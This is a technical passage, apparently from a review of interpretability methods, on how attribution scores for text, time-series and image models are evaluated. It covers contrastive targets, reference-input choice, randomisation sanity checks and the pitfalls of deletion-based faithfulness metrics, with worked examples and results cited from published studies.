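This difference is an example of a contrastive target, which explains why the model produced one output rather than another. The alternative output is called the foil. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, developed such explanations for text classifiers, and Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended three attribution methods to language models in the same spirit. For a gradient method, the score of token i comes from

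∂[q(target) − q(foil)] / ∂xᵢ

where q is the model's output for a possible next token. Whether q is a raw score or a log-probability makes no difference, because the term that converts one into the other is the same for both tokens and cancels.

In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which mostly explains why the next word ends in "-ing". An attribution that compares "barking" with the foil "crying" shows that "dog" favours "barking", and one that uses "walking" as the foil shows that "stop" does.

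Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences where grammar decides between two words. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores identified the deciding word better overall, and ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. This is mainly evidence that contrastive scores are plausible.

Ten graduate students predicted which of two words GPT-2 had favoured, giving 4,000 answers in total. Explanations improved their accuracy slightly, from 61.4 per cent without one to 64.0 per cent with gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version.

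A contrastive score applies only to the foil used to compute it, so the foil should be something the model might realistically have produced. Contrasting "barking" with "the" would produce scores that mostly reflect grammar. An auditor who cares about one aspect of an agent's action, such as the recipient of a payment, can choose a foil that differs only in that aspect.

For a long response, a common target is the average log-probability of its tokens:

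(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

x is the input and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response, which stay fixed while the user changes x. This target covers everything the model wrote, but it dilutes local effects. Suppose a 200-token response contains a five-token date, and removing a source lowers the log-probability of each date token by 2 without changing the others. The average falls by only 0.05, while scoring the date alone would show the full drop of 2 per token.

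Yan and colleagues describe a useful check for attributions with a narrow target, such as one sentence of a response. They hide the units that scored highest for that sentence and test whether its log-probability falls more than that of the other sentences. They applied the check to a simple baseline that picks the seconds of audio most similar to the sentence. Hiding those seconds lowered the sentence's log-probability per token by 0.031 more than hiding random seconds did, but by only 0.005 more than it lowered that of the other sentences. The baseline had found audio that mattered to the response in general. For leave-one-out, these differences were 0.133 and 0.105.

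With a classifier or a policy, the user can also compute an attribution map for the second-highest-scoring class or action. If it looks the same as the map for the top-scoring one, neither map explains why the top one scored higher.

### When zero is a real value

Zero is the usual default for both the reference input of integrated gradients and the replacement value of perturbation methods. A function of one variable shows what can go wrong:

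f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x|)

Suppose a model's output is 1 at x = 0 and falls to 0 as x moves one step away in either direction. If the input x and the reference x′ are both 0, integrated gradients multiplies by x − x′ = 0 and gives x a score of 0. But replacing x with a typical value of 1 drops the output from 1 to 0, so the output depended entirely on x.

With a single input, completeness makes the score equal to f(x) − f(x′), which makes it easy to compare references.

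| Reference input | Output at the reference | Score of x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over values drawn from a standard normal distribution | 0.37 | 0.63 |

This is a practical problem for sensor data. Engineers usually subtract each variable's average before training, so 0 stands for an average reading. If a network classifies a patient as stable because the heart rate is exactly average, an attribution with a zero reference misses that reason. Leave-one-out with 0 as the replacement fails in the same way. Ancona and colleagues note that gradient times input and relevance propagation can both be read as implicitly using a zero reference, so switching to either doesn't help.

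More generally, integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any feature that has the same value in the input and the reference. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) adds that a rotation angle of 0 is a specific position and that some variables can never be 0.

### Other reference inputs

Using the mean of the data as the reference avoids impossible zeros, but the mean may be a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used this reference for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection whose state loops around two centres. All three variables got low scores near the middle. Low scores are likely there whatever a network has learned, because each score includes the distance from the reference, which is small near the middle.

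*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that random noise is no closer to real data. Noise is still useful for checking how much the scores depend on the reference. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) did this by running integrated gradients once with zeros and once with noise that matched the mean and variance of the training data.

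*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) explains a network that infers physical exertion from heart recordings. It uses a recording made at rest as the reference, since cardiologists also judge changes against the resting state. The main difficulty was timing, because a heartbeat in one recording that lines up with a pause in the other produces high scores unrelated to exertion. The resting recording was therefore shifted by up to one heartbeat to match the other as closely as possible. The resulting scores show what distinguishes the recording from rest, so they would miss anything that exertion leaves unchanged.

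*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reference on the decision boundary, where the network is undecided between classes, and tests the idea on synthetic data. But an input that leaves the network undecided can still contain signal. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a picture of a microscope can be altered slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and that an attribution using it as the reference would partly describe the microscope. They recommend a reference that scores near zero and also contains no signal.

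For text, one argument for using the all-zero embedding as the reference is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports distortions near the start of the path from the reference to the input in language models. It attributes them to attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their content, and suggests that the distortions contributed to the method's weaker results on a deletion test.

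### Inputs the model has never seen

Zeros, blanks and half-finished paths can all produce inputs unlike the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) illustrate the problem with a model that judges the sentiment of single words. A word's score is the drop in the model's positive rating when the word is replaced with a mask token, a special symbol for a missing word. The training data contained no mask tokens, so the model's rating of one depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. If the model rates "happy" 0.95 and the mask token 0.90, "happy" scores 0.05. A model from another training run might rate "happy" the same but the mask token 0.20, which would raise the score to 0.75.

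One study compared five ways of removing random tokens from the inputs of two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was more unusual for the model. Inserting a mask token or blocking attention to the removed token reduced accuracy the least. Setting the embedding to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token, and deleting tokens lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention. Averaging over substitutes sampled from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

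Accuracy is a rough measure here because a fluent substitute can reverse a sentence's meaning without looking strange. The good result for mask tokens may not carry over to most current text generators, because they were not trained to fill in masked words as BERT and RoBERTa were.

Hase and colleagues also tried adding damaged copies of the inputs to the training data. Accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points on damaged inputs and fell by an average of 0.7 points on intact ones, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, and the attribution then explains the newly trained model rather than one already in use.

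Users of an already trained language model have to choose among imperfect ways to remove part of the input. Deletion is simple but shifts everything that follows, and deleting a tool result from an agent log leaves a tool call without its result. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position and treats the missing token as if it could be any token in the vocabulary. Yan and colleagues replace the removed part with an empty placeholder of the same length, such as blank tokens, silence or black frames.

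They also found that replacing every token of a text passage with the same average embedding works badly. The log-probability of the response fell by 1.70 per token whichever passage they hid, which made each response token about five and a half times less likely. With blank tokens the fall was 0.03. On audio and video the two kinds of replacement gave similar results, so a replacement that works on one kind of data still needs testing on another.

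### A test of the replacement itself

Hsieh and colleagues compared three ways to replace removed units, using nine datasets, three each of images, audio and EEG. The replacements were zeros, interpolation from the surrounding data, and their own method, adversarial information masking. This method first changes the whole input slightly, in ten steps, in the direction that most increases the network's error. The permitted change is just large enough to bring accuracy down to about chance. The method then copies the altered values into only the units the tester wants to remove.

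For each replacement, they ran a deletion test. They measured faithfulness as the difference in accuracy between removing high-scored units first and removing low-scored units first, divided by the accuracy lost when every unit is replaced. A random ranking should give a value of 0, so any other value points to a fault in the replacement or the test.

| Data and unit | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
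|---|---|---|---|
| Images, regions | −0.001 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| Audio, waveform | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Audio, spectrogram | 0.002 | 0.088 | 0.001 |
| EEG, electrodes | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| EEG, time windows | 0.126 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| EEG, frequency bands | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Zeros cause almost no such bias on images but a good deal on EEG, so a tester who checked them only on photographs would miss the problem. For EEG time windows, the best attribution method had a gap of 0.501 with zeros, so the gap for random scores was a quarter as large.

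The choice of replacement also affected which attribution method looked best. In all six rows of the table, the best method with adversarial values differed from the best with either of the other two replacements, although some of the margins were tiny. The effect was much larger for the plain gradient on spectrograms. Its gap was 0.657 with interpolation, the best of all the methods, and 0.003 with adversarial values, about the same as random scores.

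These results are stronger evidence against relying on a single replacement than for adopting the adversarial one. Adversarial values come from the gradient of the network's error, which may favour attribution methods based on the size of the gradient. The study includes no planted answers that would show which ranking is right, and no language models. Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether removing high-scored units ranked the attribution methods in the same order as removing low-scored units. Adversarial values gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of unit, but interpolation was more consistent for all three networks trained on ImageNet.

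Any user can check an attribution against a random ranking. If removing randomly chosen units does nearly as much damage as removing the top-scored ones, the cause may be the choice of replacement for the removed units, widespread redundancy or a poor attribution. Repeating the comparison with a second replacement helps separate these explanations.

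## Repeating the randomisation test on text and time series

On text and sensor readings, a tester can't reliably see whether scrambling the model's weights has changed an attribution map, so the randomisation test relies entirely on numerical comparison. The tester has to choose which layers to scramble, how to measure similarity and how much similarity to expect by chance.

### Choosing the layers, the measure and the reference

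It is safest to judge an attribution method on a network with every layer scrambled, including the first, which for text is the embedding. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, scrambled Aurora, a large weather-forecasting model, step by step from the output end. The attribution maps lost all their structure only when the scrambling reached the parts that take in the weather data.

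Scrambling a single layer gives results that are harder to interpret. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains why a network considers two images similar, reports rank correlations of about 0.1 for three layers scrambled individually and 0.92 for a fourth. In the cascades, which scrambled the layers cumulatively from either end, no correlation exceeded 0.30. The 0.92 therefore reflects a property of that layer and doesn't mean that the method ignores the network.

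The target output should stay the same throughout the test, even if the scrambled network now predicts another class. Otherwise the attribution scores may change only because they explain a different output.

Similarity measures can disagree badly. Cosine similarity, a common choice for text, is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative scores. The maps (4, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 4) rank their units in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.95. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports such a disagreement on medical images. After full scrambling, one method's maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but the rank correlation was negative and the top tenth of the map overlapped hardly more than expected by chance.

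Rank correlation can miss changes too. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), scrambling the last three layers of an image classifier left one method's rank correlation at about 1.00, while SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure, fell to about 0.5. The same method can therefore look unresponsive or moderately responsive, depending on which measure a tester reports.

The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of n units averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). This standard deviation is 0.45 for six words and 0.02 for 2,500 independent readings. A correlation of 0.5 on one short sentence can therefore easily arise by chance, so the tester needs to average over many sentences. Real readings aren't independent, and smooth maps can resemble each other by accident, so Koprolin and colleagues compared their correlations with those of spatial noise.

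The similarity between maps from properly trained networks also helps in interpreting the test. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise*, trained networks on electrocardiograms (ECGs), electrical recordings of the heart, ten times from different random starting weights. For most of their 12 attribution methods, the average correlation between the resulting maps was between 0.41 and 0.65, but it was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for Guided GradCAM. A correlation of 0.2 after scrambling would therefore be a large drop for SmoothGrad, but for Guided GradCAM it would be close to the correlation between two properly trained networks.

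### Images and text compared

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the test on an Inception network that classified images and on BERT, which they trained further to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They scrambled each network from the output downwards, with ten random draws per layer.

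The main comparison used two versions of integrated gradients, one with the usual factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), called the input multiplier, and one without it. This factor depends only on the input and the reference input, so scrambling the network can't change it.

On images, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third step on, while those with it still showed the picture. SSIM was almost half as large without the multiplier. On text, the median cosine similarity was close to 0 for both versions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attributions are more sensitive to scrambling on text than on images.

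To see what the multiplier does, suppose an input has three readings, the reference is zero, and scrambling reverses the order of the gradients.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, scrambled | 30 | 1 | 2 |

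The rank correlation between the two sets of gradients is −1, the strongest possible disagreement. Multiplying the gradients by the input raises the rank correlation to +0.5 and the cosine similarity from 0.71 to 0.96. Reading 1 then ranks first in both sets because its value is large.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain the text result by noting that a token's embedding has no visible structure like a picture's, and that they add up the products for all its numbers to get one score per token. Positive and negative products then largely cancel. If the three numbers in the example were the embedding (10, −10, 1) of a single token, its total score would go from −18 in the trained network to +22 in the scrambled one. Sensor readings usually keep their individual scores, so their products don't cancel in this way, and a spike in the recording can still show up in the scrambled network's map.

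The contrast between images and text is less secure than the explanation, because the contrast relies on different measures: SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues used rank correlation for both, the values on images were close to 0 from the first scrambled layer, with or without the multiplier. On text the median was also near 0, with a wider spread. The results come from one to ten examples of each kind.

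Some of the change in the image maps may be calculation error. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes with the input. For integrated gradients with the multiplier, it averaged 2.8 on the trained Inception network, about 1,200 after the second step and 12.7 million after the third. They suspect that scrambling made the network's function so jagged that the integral became inaccurate. On BERT, infidelity stayed low.

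They advise computing attributions with and without the multiplier. If the highest-scoring units are the same only when the multiplier is present, the size of the input may be determining the ranking.

### Nine methods on time series

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022, later revised) tested nine methods on time series in 729 experiments. Two convolutional networks classified whole recordings from six public datasets. Two other networks, U-Time and a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network), labelled every time step of recordings from an electric screwdriver.

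Two of the nine methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, are new here. LIME changes the input many times and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the network's outputs. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values in a similar way.

Their sanity score is the average SSIM between the original map M and the map Mᵢ after step i of the cascade, with the sign reversed so that higher is better:

sanity = −(1/L) Σᵢ SSIM(M, Mᵢ)

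L is the number of layers, and they average the result over all recordings. If three steps gave SSIMs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the score would be −0.3.

Of the other five measures, faithfulness here means a deletion test that replaces high-scored readings with average values. Class sensitivity is high if the maps for the most and least likely classes differ. Robustness is high if a little noise in the recording barely changes the map, and stability is high if recordings of the same class get similar maps. Localisation is high if the high scores fall on the stretch of the recording that carries the label.

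The table shows where Löffler and colleagues single out a method as strong or weak. A dash means that they do neither.

| Method | Sanity | Faithfulness | Class sensitivity | Robustness | Stability | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | high | – | – | low | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | high | low | low | – | high | low |
| SmoothGrad | – | – | – | low | low | – |
| Guided backpropagation | low | – | low | – | – | – |
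| GradCAM | – | high | high | high | – | high |
| Guided GradCAM | low | high | – | high | high | – |
| Relevance propagation | low | – | – | high | – | low |
| LIME | high | – | – | low | low | – |
| Kernel SHAP | high | – | – | high | low | low |

No method scored best on all six measures. GradCAM had the best results overall, but its faithfulness was comparatively low in a second version of the deletion test, which replaced a continuous stretch of the recording instead of separate readings. No method worked reliably on the LSTM. Löffler and colleagues found that the choice of dataset affected the scores far more than the choice between the two convolutional networks.

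The perturbation methods scored well on sanity, but so did maps of random numbers, for the same reason that noisy gradients did well on photographs. A high sanity score is therefore not enough to tell a good method from a useless one. On one dataset the random maps also scored 0.57 for faithfulness, which Löffler and colleagues call relatively high. They conclude that the faithfulness of the other methods on that dataset is not entirely reliable.

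### Heart and brain recordings disagree

Two later studies reached different conclusions about some of the same methods. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) used simulated brain recordings in which the location of each signal was known. It compared 12 methods on networks trained to recognise a signal's timing, frequency or position on the scalp. Attributions from relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and gradient times input changed both when the weights were scrambled and when the training labels were. Those from the plain gradient changed too little to pass the test, the reverse of what Löffler and colleagues found.

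Arends and colleagues scrambled one of their ECG networks in steps. The network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For all 12 methods, the correlation between the new attribution maps and the originals fell within the first three steps, about as fast as the network's performance. The correlation dropped nearly to zero for most methods, but not for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation.

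All three studies found fault with guided backpropagation, but they disagree about relevance propagation. Different versions of the method probably don't explain the disagreement, because Löffler and colleagues and the EEG study both used the basic rule with a stabiliser. The input multiplier doesn't explain it either, because integrated gradients has one too and scored high on sanity in the same experiments where relevance propagation scored low.

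Part of the disagreement over the plain gradient may come from the treatment of signs. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used the software library Captum, as did Arends and colleagues, and its plain-gradient function drops the signs by default. Binder and colleagues point out that unsigned scores may also have skewed the original image tests. Differences in data, networks and similarity measures could also explain the disagreement, so a published pass on one sensor dataset is weak evidence about another.

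### Large language models and forecasting models

Very few tests cover the models people now use most. No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to scramble a large language model's weights and compare its token attributions before and after. Recent work usually checks such attributions by removing tokens. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the highest-scored tokens to zero in six models, from GPT-2 Large to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

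The closest evidence on text comes from an older paper, *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), which computed attributions for untrained text classifiers and found that they beat random scores on a fidelity test. The paper counts this as a failure, but an untrained network still computes some function of the words, and a faithful method should describe that function better than chance. The result does show that beating random scores is not evidence that an attribution reflects anything the model learned. In the same study, attributions ranked the words differently for two classifiers that made identical predictions but had started from different random weights.

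*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the idea behind the randomisation test to internal features of Pythia language models instead of input attributions. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and automatically scored how well a person could understand each feature. Features from randomly initialised models could also get apparently meaningful scores. Token attributions on large models could have a similar problem, but nobody seems to have checked.

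Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to running the test, at least for gradient methods. But the tester needs the model's weights, so the test can't be run on models available only as an online service. Someone who scores an agent log with a substitute model can randomise only the substitute's weights.

General-purpose forecasting models have hardly been tested more. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) applies integrated gradients to TimesFM, a model that forecasts series it was not trained on, but it runs its numerical checks on other models, by inserting and deleting parts of the input. The nearest case is the test on Aurora, but its inputs are weather maps, which resemble images.

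Koprolin and colleagues compared four attribution methods on three forecasts, including one of humidity over the Alps, using five random draws for each forecast. When every layer was scrambled, the maps from integrated gradients and two perturbation methods became nearly constant in all 15 runs. The plain gradient's maps became nearly constant in 10 runs and kept very little structure in the other five.

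All four methods pass, but this kind of collapse makes the test easy to pass. If a scrambled model's output barely depends on its input, a perturbation method must return scores near zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports this for LIME and Kernel SHAP on a fully scrambled image classifier. Correlation with a constant map is undefined, so the paper sets the similarity to 0 by convention. The test is worth repeating with fewer layers scrambled, so that the output still varies with the input.

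### Wrong scores can pass

Scores that depend on the weights can still be wrong, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient. For example, if a programming error reverses the sign of every score, the most helpful unit comes last. The error reverses the maps from both before and after scrambling the weights, so the correlation between them doesn't change, and the faulty program passes whenever the correct one does.

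The simulated brain recordings are a less artificial example. GradCAM passed the scrambling tests on all three tasks, but it was among the worst methods at locating a signal in time. It relies on the last convolutional layer, where repeated pooling has already merged neighbouring time steps. The plain gradient located the signal well on the same task, but its maps changed too little after scrambling.

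Arends and colleagues saw a similar reversal on ECGs. They replaced the highest-scored 30 per cent of each recording with slightly noisy values interpolated from neighbouring readings, then measured how well the networks could still tell patients with a condition from those without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Performance fell from above 0.95 to about 0.50 when the scores came from SmoothGrad, the largest drop of any method, but was still 0.92 when they came from GradCAM. GradCAM had passed the scrambling test, while SmoothGrad had not fully passed it.

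## Deletion scores and how they mislead

The ECG result came from a deletion test, the usual evidence that an attribution method works on a sequence. The test combines many model runs into one score, and several things besides attribution quality can affect that score.

### Computing the degradation score

The test starts by ranking the units of an input from the highest score to the lowest. The tester replaces them one after another from the top of the ranking down and records the target output after each step. The tester then goes back to the original input and does the same from the bottom up. The degradation score is the average gap between the two series of outputs:

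DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

Lᵢ is the output after removing the i least relevant units, Mᵢ is the output after removing the i most relevant ones, and m is the number of steps. If the output is a probability, the score lies between −1 and 1. A random ranking should score about 0 on average, and a negative score means that the low-scored units mattered more.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses a small model whose output is the sum of four contributions, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing a unit takes away its contribution. Suppose an attribution method ranks the four units correctly.

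| Units removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, most relevant first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Output, least relevant first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.0, so the degradation score is 0.25. If the tester stops after two units, the same ranking scores 0.35. The last gap is always 0 because no input is left in either case.

Some deletion tests remove parts of the input only in order from highest score to lowest, which can hide how little a ranking achieves. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) ran the test on a ResNet-50 image classifier in that order and in reverse. Removing the highest-scored parts first lowered the output by an average of 0.628 for GradCAM and 0.599 for random scores. The gap between the two orders was 0.424 for GradCAM and 0.008 for random scores.

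### Classes that hardly react

Suppose a detector labels a recording "event" if it contains a spike and "no event" otherwise. Replacing readings with zeros can erase a spike but can't create one. On a recording without a spike, the probability of "no event" therefore stays the same in both deletion orders, and every attribution method gets a degradation score of 0. A method that scores 0.8 on recordings with an event would average 0.4 if half the test recordings contained one, and 0.08 if only a tenth did.

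Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real data in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They tested five attribution methods on four public datasets and two convolutional networks, using six ways of replacing readings and a further set of constants. They removed readings in steps of 2 per cent until half the recording was gone. On FordB, a two-class dataset, the scores for one class stayed close to 0 under all six replacements, while those for the other varied widely.

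To measure the effect, they subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes it is

DS_c = DS − α × ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

where DS₀ and DS₁ are the averages for each class and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 and equal numbers of recordings in both classes, the result is simply the average of the worse class. On the FordA dataset, the adjustment took the score of occlusion from 0.205 to −0.001 on one network when the test replaced readings with zeros. One class must therefore have averaged about 0.41 and the other about 0. The drop was much smaller on a dataset of electrical devices, from 0.271 to 0.226, but that dataset has seven classes, and averaging over all pairs of classes may understate the problem.

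The adjustment reveals the problem but doesn't fix it. In the spike example, a perfect attribution for a quiet recording would still score 0. Scoring each class separately is more informative, and so is adding a second replacement that can push the prediction the other way, such as a stretch copied from a recording with an event.

Baer and colleagues suspect that networks learn to associate particular values with a class, so inserting such a value can strengthen the prediction it was meant to weaken. Their results with constant replacement values fit this explanation. On FordB, occlusion's adjusted score on one network was 0.039 when the replacement value was 0.5 and −0.076 when it was −1.

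A class may also score badly because the attributions for it really are worse. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), from the same group, tests this on artificial recordings in which the time steps that matter are known. Each recording had 150 time steps of random noise with one pattern added at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. The two classes differed either only in the pattern's strength or only in its length, so the four patterns gave eight datasets. The researchers computed degradation scores and measured how well the attribution scores picked out the time steps with the pattern.

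The two measures were usually higher for different classes. Attributions located the stronger or longer pattern better in seven of the eight datasets, but degradation scores were higher for the weaker or shorter pattern in six. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The contrast was especially sharp for sine waves of different strengths. On one network, when deleted values were replaced with zeros, all three attribution methods located the strong wave better, but their degradation scores were at most 0.23 for the strong wave and at least 0.51 for the weak one.

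The fault may lie in the location measure instead of the degradation score. A network may also need the steps where a pattern is absent to recognise that the pattern lasts 30 time steps and not 60, but the location measure counts those steps as mistakes. Baer and colleagues add that a network may need only the edges of a level shift, not the whole stretch. Even so, a high degradation score isn't evidence that the attribution has found the pattern that separates the classes.

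### Effects that cancel

Many tests on time series remove all the highest-scored readings at once and measure how far the prediction moves. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that the effects of readings for and against the prediction can then cancel out. Suppose removing one reading lowers a probability by 0.3, removing another raises it by 0.3, and removing either of two others lowers it by 0.05. The test gives 0 to a method that correctly picks the first two, because the probability ends where it began, and 0.1 to a method that picks the two minor readings.

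Their remedy, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), adds up the size of the change at every step:

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

F gives the probabilities of all classes, xₖ is the input without its k highest-scored readings, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute changes over the classes. If only one class is counted, the score for the correct choice in the example changes to 0.6 and the score for the wrong one stays at 0.1. A companion measure removes the lowest-scored readings first, and a smaller total is better on that measure.

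Jang and colleagues compared the old and new measures on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, with a network that predicts whether a patient will die. In the table, TIMING is their new method, and Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are recent attribution methods designed for time series.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% at once (lower is better) | CPD over 50 removals (higher is better) |
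|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute score | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

On the old measure, integrated gradients did worse than Extrmask when its scores were ranked by absolute value, but better than every other method when the same scores were ranked with their signs. On the cumulative measure, integrated gradients ranked by absolute value came second only to TIMING, a modified version of it. TIMING keeps random stretches of the recording at their actual values along the path from the reference input. This makes the intermediate inputs closer to real recordings, but the scores no longer have to add up to the change in output.

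Any back-and-forth movement of the output raises the cumulative measure (CPD). Jang and colleagues warn that someone could inflate the total by alternating readings with positive and negative scores. CPD also disagreed with the planted answers in an artificial dataset called Switch-Feature. ContraLSP found the planted readings with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.85, against 0.92 and 0.43 for integrated gradients, yet integrated gradients had the higher CPD, 0.196 to 0.158. The network may not have relied on all the planted readings, so the result doesn't show which measure is right.

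### Tests that resemble the method they judge

In the hospital comparison, the testers replaced removed readings with zeros, and zero was also the reference input for integrated gradients. Such a match can determine which method scores best. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, since it assigns importance to units by removing them. When the test removes a single word, it is the leave-one-out method. A good result may therefore mean only that the method being tested resembles the deletion test.

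They showed this with three methods on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that BERT predicts are likely there. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing everything else with padding tokens, which stand for empty space. The three tests in the table alter the text in these same ways, and higher scores are better in each column.

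| Method | Delete high-scored words | Replace high-scored words with BERT's suggestions | Replace low-scored words with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method won the test that most resembled it, so anyone who ran only one test could have reported any of the three methods as the best, depending on which test they chose. HEDGE came last in the two tests it did not win.

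Zhou and Shah (2022) argue in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that if the deletion score is what matters, one can search for the ranking that maximises it and skip attribution methods. They used beam search, which builds a ranking one unit at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings at each step. Their measure equals the degradation score apart from a factor that depends on sentence length. On film reviews, the search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.481 for integrated gradients, 0.469 for leave-one-out and 0.006 for random scores.

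Zhou and Shah tuned a ranking to a deletion test and found that it also did well on average on other deletion measures and was competitive on tests with planted answers. A method's resemblance to its test therefore doesn't prove that its attributions are wrong. But the deletion score isn't independent evidence for such a method, and a planted-answer test is more useful for methods that work by removing units.

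### Comparing models, and images with text

In the worked case, a perfect ranking had a degradation score of only 0.25. Edin and colleagues compare that model with another whose four contributions are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, where a perfect ranking scores 0.55. The attributions are equally faithful, but the second model depends mostly on one unit, so removing that unit does more damage.

Interactions between units also change the highest deletion score that any order of removal can reach. Edin and colleagues use the average fall in output over all removal steps, known as AOPC ("area over the perturbation curve"). Suppose a model outputs 0.7 if either of two units is present, plus 0.3 if either of two others is. No order of removal gives an average fall above 0.6. If each amount instead requires both units in its pair, the maximum is 0.925.

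Trained language models differ just as much. On short restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues count eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compare such scores across models. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can produce:

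(AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The limits are 0.50 to 0.75 for the first additive model and 0.35 to 0.90 for the second. When rescaled between these limits, an AOPC of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for the first model and 0.64 for the second.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every deletion order, which is feasible only for up to about a dozen units. Beam search can approximate the limits. With BERT on one data-centre GPU, the search took about a minute for 100 units and ten minutes for 512 tokens. Keeping five partial rankings at each step was enough for most datasets, but a collection of news articles needed 1,000, perhaps because several words in the articles matter only in combination.

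Rescaling changed the ranking of models far more than the ranking of attribution methods. For scores from removing the most relevant words first, the rank correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for models, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods within a model. Rescaling is therefore usually unnecessary for choosing a method for one model, but it is needed to support a claim that a new way of training makes a model easier to explain.

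Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison between images and text by applying the same measures to nine image classifiers and five models that classify film reviews. They averaged the deletion measures with others, such as how closely one model's map resembles the average map over several models, to give each method one score per model.

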